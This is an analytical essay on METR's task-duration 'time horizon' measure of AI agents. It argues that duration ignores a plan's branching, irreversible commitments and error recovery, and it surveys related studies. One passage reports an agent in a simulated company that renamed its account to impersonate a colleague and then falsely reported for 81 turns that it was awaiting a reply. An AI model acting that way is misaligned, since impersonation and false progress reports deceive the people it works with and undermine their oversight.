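# Plan depth, branching and irreversible commitments: what task duration leaves out

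## How task duration measures AI capability

In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon, a measure of how hard a task an AI system can complete. METR measures difficulty by the task's duration, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's time horizon is the duration at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. For example, a system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now among the best-known charts of AI progress.

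One objection to measuring capability by task duration is that duration ignores the structure of a plan. A ten-minute task may involve several irreversible decisions, and an eight-hour task only one important decision. The strength of this objection depends on what METR's number represents and how METR calculates it.

Grading work by time is older than AI evaluation. Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied large organisations from the 1950s on, graded jobs by their "time span of discretion", the longest period someone in the job works on an assignment using their own judgement before a superior can tell whether that judgement was sound. A machine operator's span might be a day and a chief executive's many years. Jaques counted calendar time until review, whereas METR counts hours of work. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale for machines called "t-AGI" (AGI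 is artificial general intelligence). A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t for the task, so a one-minute AGI is much weaker than a one-month AGI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which sets out METR's method, credits Ngo with the idea of expressing AI capabilities in human time and contributes a way to measure them.

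### From human times to a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as quickly as they can. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

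METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs, according to its regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run, and if the score is not simply pass or fail, METR converts it to success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance.

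The last stage is a curve. For each agent METR fits the equation

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

in which *t* is the duration of the task, and *h* and *β* are the values that best match the agent's successes and failures. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when x is zero. That happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon. The other value, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

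With natural logarithms, the equation means that the odds of success are (h/t) raised to the power *β*. Suppose *β* is 1 and the horizon is two hours. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on a half-hour task, where the odds are 4 to 1, and 20% of the time on an eight-hour task, where they are 1 to 4.

Duration is the only property of the task in this equation, so anything else that makes a task hard for a machine appears as scatter around the curve. The fit was good on the original suite, where the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on that suite, but when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it had succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If duration alone determined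 difficulty, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds on nearly all of those tasks. Some other property of the tasks also matters a lot, though the split doesn't show whether it is the shape of the plan or something else, such as how familiar the material is.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

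### What the tasks are

The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, RE-Bench supplied 7 machine learning research problems of eight hours each, and METR wrote 66 single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the agent has to pick the shell script (a list of commands for the operating system) from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". In an eight-hour task, the agent starts with a Python program for testing trading decisions and has to make it about 30 times faster by writing custom CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, while preserving everything the original could do.

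METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. By this definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Some structure therefore enters the measure through METR's selection of tasks, though the equation has no term for it.

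### The latest values

In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed humans on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. The values in the table are from this suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from METR's January announcement.

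| System | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

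The January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in its statistical model, and the fix lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus put the new top of the chart at 16 hours, right at that limit. The limit exists because METR estimates the duration at which an agent fails half the time, which requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few to set an upper bound on the estimate.

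On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the results differed for work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

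Companies have begun to sort their own work in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates for the two classes differ by 11 percentage points. Success rates vary far more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The comparison is rough, because these are internal estimates and the kinds of work may also differ in length, but it is consistent with the GPT-5 split.

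### What the number does not mean

Thomas Kwa, in a note that METR published in January 2026, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. A twelve-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person twelve hours, not to how long the system can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error.

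A model's time horizon also doesn't carry over to every kind of work. Kwa reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The strongest challenge to duration as a measure comes from SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, and Kwa writes that he still does not know why.

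A task's duration also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried AI agents on real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the people who maintain that code, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. A two-hour task is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. This kind of uncertainty affects individual values much more than the trend. In the re-analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

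METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks. By METR's own account, none involves other autonomous agents and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin quotes this account against METR in *Against the METR graph*. Kwa is wary of reading much into horizons of months or years, because most projects of that length need collaboration and the suite has no tasks with repeated exchanges between the agent and a person. Kwa thinks the present tasks don't determine whether a system with a three-year horizon would replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

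### A plan as a tree

The objection about structure is easiest to see if we draw a plan as a tree. A wedding guest is at home in a small town at nine in the morning and has to be at the wedding in the city by three. That situation is the root, and its branches are the guest's first three options: drive, catch the ten o'clock express, or wait for the noon coach. Each option leads to a new situation with options of its own. If the guest drives, they can take the motorway or the coast road. If they take the train, they find two expresses at facing platforms and have to pick one. Every path ends with the guest either at the wedding or somewhere else.

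Most of the traveller's steps, such as finding shoes, walking to the station and queueing for a ticket, involve no choice, so a diagram of them would be a line without forks. The line forks where the traveller has more than one option. It also forks at events nobody chooses, such as a motorway jam, and the traveller may have to pick a route before knowing whether there will be one.

Steps differ in whether the traveller can undo them. Someone who has walked to the station can still walk home and fetch the car, losing half an hour. Once the doors of the express close, with the next stop two hours away, the traveller can no longer go back for the car. Boarding is a point of no return, or irreversible step. Boarding the right train does no harm, but boarding the wrong one puts the traveller in a dead end, a part of the tree from which no path reaches the wedding in time, even though hours of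 uneventful travel are still to come.

To time this journey as it times a task, METR would send several people, exclude anyone who boarded the wrong train, and take the geometric mean of the remaining times, which might be four hours. In METR's data, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa defends leaving out the failures on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. On the journey to the wedding, though, the second platform would affect how many people failed but not the measured time, which would still be four hours if the station had only one platform.

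## The argument that duration leaves out a plan's structure

The station with two facing platforms is a small case of a general argument against using time horizons to judge how well an AI system would carry out a plan:

1. Tasks of the same duration can differ in how many consequential choices they contain, how many options each choice offers, and how many steps are irreversible. A choice is consequential if the options differ greatly in the chance of success they leave.
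2. Those differences change the chance of success.
3. Benchmark tasks do not vary in these ways as open-ended plans do. A plan is open-ended if nobody has listed the options in advance and other agents may respond to it.
4. So a system's time horizon on a benchmark need not carry over to open-ended plans.

The argument doesn't imply that time horizons overstate what AI systems can do, because a system might do better on an open-ended plan than on benchmark tasks of the same duration if mistakes in the plan are easy to fix.

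Tasks of equal duration can differ in structure. A month of work might be a long series of similar chores or the proof of one difficult theorem. The online essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists repetitiveness, the number of subtasks and intrinsic difficulty among the things that duration compresses into a single number. It adds that our confidence that people can finish long tasks applies only to repetitive ones.

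*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 22 minutes and 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it used those two actions to rename its own account "Alex Turner" and send the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

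### A long task and a short one

Suppose that at each step an agent makes a mistake with probability *e*, and that with probability *r*, the recovery probability, it notices the mistake and repairs it before it ruins the task. A step then ruins the task with probability *e*(1 − *r*). If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product over all of them:

$$P = \prod_i \big(1 - e_i(1 - r_i)\big)$$

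In one invented task, an engineer moves a company's customer records to a new database. The work is long, but automatic tests catch nearly every mistake, and the old database stays in place until the end. In another, a tenant negotiates an office lease over the phone. The call is short, but the tenant has to make six commitments, which are hard-to-reverse choices made before the relevant facts are known. Here, the tenant doesn't know what the landlord would have accepted.

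| | Database migration | Lease negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 40 hours | 40 minutes |
| Steps that could ruin the task | 200 | 6 |
| Error rate per step | 5% | 15% |
| Recovery probability | 95% | 0% |
| Chance that a given step ruins the task | 0.25% | 15% |
| Chance of success | 61% | 38% |

The agent makes about ten mistakes in a typical migration and about one in the negotiation, yet it succeeds more often in the migration. METR's curve cannot reproduce this order, because the migration is longer and predicted success always falls as duration rises. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope *β* of 1, the curve predicts 75% for the negotiation and 5% for the migration. The gap is just as clear at equal duration. A 40-minute stretch of the migration, which is as long as the negotiation, contains three or four steps, and the agent gets through it 99% of the time.

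These figures depend heavily on the recovery probability. If it falls from 95% to 90%, the migration succeeds 37% of the time, slightly less often than the negotiation. If the agent never repairs anything, it finishes the migration about once in 28,500 attempts. The example shows that structure can matter more than duration, but whether it does in practice depends on how much recovery varies between real tasks.

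### How often agents repair their mistakes

How often agents recover from mistakes seems to vary a good deal. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Recovery depended on the task and the feedback from the environment, not on the scaffold. Software agents often failed to see their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

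The second of these patterns shows that a mistake can be noticed without being repaired. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, using Anthropic's Claude as the annotator. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem, but no response removed it. This sample can't be used to estimate how often agents recover in general, because it excludes runs that succeeded because the agent recovered.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) compares 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than none, which is roughly what the formula predicts, since under it a single unrepaired mistake makes the task fail. But about a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, which should be impossible under the formula, so some mistakes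 are evidently harmless. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of recovery, because tasks where mistakes are easy to repair may be easier in other ways too.

Real mistakes aren't independent either. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. When mistakes cluster, more runs avoid them entirely than the average error rate would suggest, but a run that goes wrong is harder to recover. The formula shows which quantities matter, but its percentages aren't estimates for any real agent.

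So there is decent evidence that recovery affects success and that it differs between kinds of task. A defender of duration can accept both points.

### Duration as a count of chances to fail

The best reply is that duration already stands in for the number of chances to fail. A longer task has more places where an agent can go wrong, and if those places are spread fairly evenly over the work, their number is roughly proportional to the task's duration. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple version of this argument. If each step of a task fails independently with a small probability *ε*, the agent's horizon, meaning the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time, is about 0.69/*ε*. That is 69 steps with a 1% error rate and 693 with a 0.1% error rate.

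Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, removed the need to say what a step is. He borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

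$$P(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T}$$

Here *t* is the task's duration and *T* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its time horizon. Doubling the duration squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In this model, how a task is divided does not affect its risk. One 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. The model also predicts that the duration at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two.

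If Ord's model were right for every kind of task, the objection about structure would matter little in practice. Choices and irreversible steps would still exist, but each hour of work would carry about the same risk of failure. For that to hold, an agent would need about the same half-life on every kind of task. In the invented tasks, an agent that succeeds on 61% of 40-hour migrations has a half-life of about 55 hours, while one that succeeds on 38% of 40-minute negotiations has a half-life of about 28 minutes. An agent with both success rates has no single half-life.

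Ord notes in a footnote that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging over them would make the hazard seem to fall as tasks get longer. For example, a benchmark might consist half of migration-like tasks and half of negotiation-like tasks at every duration. Suppose an agent succeeds on 74% of its half-hour tasks, 61% of its one-hour tasks, 51% of its two-hour tasks and 48% of its four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the benchmark, the four-hour rate would be the square of the two-hour rate, or 26%. The curve flattens even though the hazard is constant within every task, because the agent fails nearly all the negotiations of two hours or more. Its remaining successes are nearly all migrations, which hardly get riskier with length.

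The same effect may explain why the people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

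### Ord's retraction and the limits of the curve

In February 2026 new fits to METR's data led Ord to withdraw the constant hazard and conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The fits used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*). Here *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people.

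The correction matters most for reliability. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a constant hazard predicts 99% success on tasks of about 100 seconds, while a *k* of 0.6 predicts it only on tasks of about 6 seconds. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. He thinks nobody knows which is right. According to METR's January note, measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each level of duration, more than the entire current suite. METR therefore can't measure the high-reliability part of the curve, which matters most for a plan in which one failure is fatal.

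The retraction may have gone too far. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. If *β* is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The Weibull fits have the same weakness, so a fitted *k* of 0.6 is compatible with agents that become more likely to fail as they go on. Demographers met this problem decades ago, when they saw that a population's death rate can level off because its frailest members have died, even though nobody is getting healthier.

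Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at the two-hour task. If the hazard changes within a task, the task that matches the two runs has a different length, longer than two hours if the hazard falls and shorter if it rises. For GPT-5 on METR's newer suite, the matching task was only about 1.4 times as long as the original, which suggests a rising hazard.

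Across Zhao's main checks, no model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. On the older suite, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. The newer suite is less clear, because none of the ten leading models has such an interval when Zhao keeps only the tasks with measured human times. The analysis also assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every duration, which the data can't confirm. Even a rising hazard could mean either that mistakes build up within a task or that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need. Zhao thinks that telling these explanations apart will require running the same task at several lengths.

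The agreement between repeated runs matters more to the argument about structure than whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. The most likely reason for the difference is that tasks of similar duration vary widely in difficulty for the same agent, as they did for GPT-5.

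Cozmin Ududec, of the UK's AI Security Institute, reached a similar point from another direction. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, splits a task into necessary steps and gives each one a probability of going well enough, on condition that the earlier steps did. The steps therefore don't have to be independent. The chance of success is the product of these probabilities, and he rewrites it as

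$$P = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\Big), \qquad s_i = -\ln p_i$$

where *sᵢ*, the surprisal of a step, is larger the less likely the step is to go well. Each step of the invented migration adds 0.0025 and the total is 0.50. Each commitment in the negotiation adds 0.16 and the total is 0.98. Duration is a good stand-in for difficulty when surprisal builds up at a similar rate per hour in every task.

Ududec fitted a model of this kind to METR's data to explain two patterns in the residuals, the differences between actual success rates and those METR's equation predicts. Certain groups of AI models do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, and certain groups of tasks are easier or harder than predicted for the same AI models. His model removed the first pattern, but the second remained, and he said he wasn't sure why.

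Nothing in these analyses shows that the missing factor is the structure of the plan. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, offers another explanation. Agents found 76% of its tasks longer than two hours hard, but also 44% of those under 30 minutes. The short tasks were hard because the agent had to read the screen and operate the software, which has little to do with commitments or dead ends.

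### Why METR counts hours

David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, has given the fullest defence of duration in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The usual way to make a benchmark harder is to pick questions that fewer people can answer. AI systems are already brilliant by that standard, since they solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they struggle with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein thinks this is because such benchmarks mostly measure expertise. If we time only people who already have the expertise, their times should more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires, and so something like agency.

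Rein would like to count the actions directly. METR has tried, but he found the idea hard to define and has become more pessimistic about it. He also admits that duration still partly reflects expertise. One of METR's longest tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. The difficulty lies more in knowing which published attack to adapt than in carrying out a long series of actions.

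Even a perfect count of actions wouldn't answer the objection. The migration has 33 times as many steps as the negotiation but is still the safer task, because fewer mistakes go uncorrected. Rein expects METR to keep using time horizons but adjust them for other properties of the task. This is close to what the critics want, if the adjustments include how easily an agent can recover from mistakes.

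*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, makes a much broader objection, that difficulty comes in kinds that have no common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but those times don't show that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is physically difficult, while talking a head of state out of a war is interpersonally difficult, and measuring both in hours doesn't put them on one scale.

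One reader replied that METR's empirical trend can be useful even without a theory of what makes tasks difficult. Researchers also rely on scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models with size and training, without being able to derive them. I think this reply works for forecasts about the kind of task METR uses, but it gives no reason to expect the same horizon on other kinds. The objection about plan structure has an advantage over the essay's because it identifies properties that researchers could count in a task and test against success rates.

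### The premise that carries the weight

One pair of examples is enough to show that tasks of equal duration can differ in structure. If recovery varies, it follows arithmetically that these differences affect success, and Rahman and colleagues found that recovery does vary. Neither point is enough to undermine the time horizon, because METR's curve describes an average. If a benchmark contains easy and hard structures in the same proportions as the work we care about, the curve already includes their effect, and someone forecasting success across many such tasks can ignore structure.

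Changing the proportions of migrations and negotiations would undermine it. On the benchmark that mixes the two equally, the agent has a time horizon of about 2 hours 24 minutes. The same agent's horizon drops to 28 minutes on negotiations alone and rises to 55 hours on migrations alone.

The argument therefore depends on benchmark tasks and open-ended plans having different mixes of structures. This is plausible, since METR says that very few tasks in its suite punish a single mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls it "contested rather than settled" whether human time on benchmarks translates to messier work. To settle the question, researchers would have to count the consequential choices and irreversible steps in both kinds of task, then check whether agents with the same time horizon succeed less often on tasks that have more of them.

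## Number of steps and sequential depth

The number of steps is the simplest part of a task's structure to count. A step is any single action, whether or not it involves a real choice. The survey *The Horizon Gap* defines a task's length this way, as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed to get from start to goal. Counting steps is also cheaper than measuring durations, because it doesn't require paying professionals to attempt the task.

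The number of steps in a task depends on what we call one action. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, count eight actions in finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars, from the first search to the checkout. If we counted clicks and keystrokes, the same purchase would take dozens, and for someone with a personal assistant it takes one request. Similarly, an AI agent working at a command line can send forty commands one at a time or send them all in one script.

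In work psychology, Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) describes a task by its products, the acts required to make them, and the information cues a person must attend to, and derives three kinds of complexity from these. Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and cues, coordinative complexity concerns how the acts depend on one another, including their order, and dynamic complexity concerns how much those relationships change during the work. A step count comes closest to component complexity and leaves out the other two. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, a later discussion of complexity in problem-solving research, takes up Wood's point that we can describe a task either by the behaviour it requires or by its physical features. The required behaviour depends partly on the instructions people receive, so the same apparatus can give two different step counts.

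The number of steps in an agent's run also depends on the agent's habits. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) counted the turns agents took on terminal tasks, which involve typing commands into a computer. In each turn, the agent sends a reply, which may contain many commands, and then reads the output. On 88 tasks from the TMax dataset, Google's Gemini took a median of 8 turns, but other models could do most of these tasks in one turn when told that was all they had.

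We need to separate a task's required length, the fewest steps that suffice, from its realised length, the number of steps a particular agent takes. An agent that clicks the same broken button 50 times during a short task increases the realised length but not the required length. Of the two, only required length is a property of the task, as duration is.

### The fewest actions that suffice

Wang, Bai and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark around required length, which they define as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal agent would need. An expert's demonstration or a solver program can establish this minimum. They started with short tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms, and checked that these were solvable. Then they lengthened the tasks, either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as a permission check,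 or by combining several independent tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs using GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both released in 2025.

As tasks grew longer, success held steady or slipped a little, then dropped sharply at a point that differed by domain. On website tasks it collapsed after very few additions, while on operating-system and database tasks it held up for longer. On robot-arm tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as they got longer. If the agent had the same chance of failing at every step, a drop from 93% to 41% would require about 12 times as many steps. The figures are noisy, with a spread of up to 23 percentage points between repeated runs, but a constant error rate seems to fit them poorly.

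These results weaken the case for required actions as a better common unit than hours, because a few extra actions hardly matter in one domain and ruin the task in another. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that no universal breaking point exists.

HORIZON also measures structure by "compositional depth", the number of nested subgoals or conditional branches in a task. A task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a compositional depth of 3, and a plain sequence has a depth of 1. But the experiments vary the number of combined subtasks, and four unrelated errands count as four subtasks even though they involve no conditional branches. METR would not count such a bundle as one long task, since it splits trivially into independent parts. The sharp drops in success as subtasks are added therefore show the effect of having more to do, and are little evidence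 about conditional plans.

One of the failed runs shows why a bundle can be harder than its parts. The agent had to add a laundry detergent to a shopping wish list and look up the total of the latest cancelled order. It added the detergent and found the total, 365.42 dollars. Then it decided it still needed to add a detergent and started searching again. Neither errand was difficult, but the agent lost track of which it had finished.

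The robot tasks are an even clearer case of length without structure. The agent knew where the cubes were and wrote its entire plan before the arms moved. It made only one round of decisions however many movements the plan contained, yet success still fell sharply.

### How accuracy per step limits length

To study length on its own, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task altogether. They began with a simple derivation. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that this probability never changes, that steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through *H* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting this equal to the success rate we want, *s*, and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can manage:

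$$p^H = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete at that success rate is about 0.69/*ε*, where *ε* is the error rate per step. This rule, from *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, is Ord's constant hazard rate with steps in place of minutes.

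Under this formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but doubles the manageable length from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. Gains on a short benchmark can therefore shrink while the length of task that a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had instructions for every step and all the information it needed. They first tested seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

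A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, but the model started well above that and became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the further accuracy dropped. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier ones are in the conversation, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This would help explain why mistakes clustered in the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

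Larger models were just as susceptible, but reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason this way kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The decline in accuracy is therefore specific to certain models, not a general law about long tasks. Failure on a long task also needn't be a failure to plan, since models failed even when they were given a plan.

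Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a reasoning model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are all 2025 models, so the absolute figures are out of date.

Adding 2,176 numbers takes thousands of steps, but no step has to wait for an unpredictable result from the one before. A room full of people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is in theory parallelisable, and they suggest more inherently sequential tasks for future versions. An agent that can run programs could compute the whole sum with one short script.

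### Work and sequential depth

Huang and colleagues separate these two senses of length with two terms from parallel computing. The work of a task is the number of operations it requires when everything about its starting state is known. Its depth, or sequential depth, is the number of rounds that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one round before choosing the commands for the next. Resizing a thousand photographs takes a lot of work but has a depth of one. Repairing a server that shows a new error message after each fix may take only five commands but has a depth of five.

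Their formal definitions are

$$D^* = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\ n_\pi(e), \qquad W^* = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} |a|$$

In the formula for depth, *π* is a strategy, a rule that uses everything the agent has seen so far to choose the next batch of commands. 𝓔 is the set of starting states that the agent cannot tell apart in advance because they differ only in details the instructions leave open, such as a program's version or a file's contents. *n* is the number of turns the strategy needs from state *e*. Depth is the number of turns the best strategy needs in the worst of these states. In the formula for work, 𝓐 is the set of all command sequences that would complete the task from the actual starting state, and work is the length in lines of the shortest one. Exploring and recovering from errors add to depth but not to work, because an agent that knew the state exactly would need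 to do neither.

Sequential depth differs from the number of steps that depend on one another. A script can check which version of a program is installed and choose its next command accordingly. This dependency adds no round, because the agent has listed the possibilities beforehand. The agent needs another round when the output is something it could not have prepared for, such as an unfamiliar error message or code that needs changing. Slow commands and outputs too long to read at once also add rounds. Sequential depth also differs from lookahead depth, which is how many steps ahead a planner must search to choose well now. A chess player makes one move per turn but may need to think ten moves ahead to choose it.

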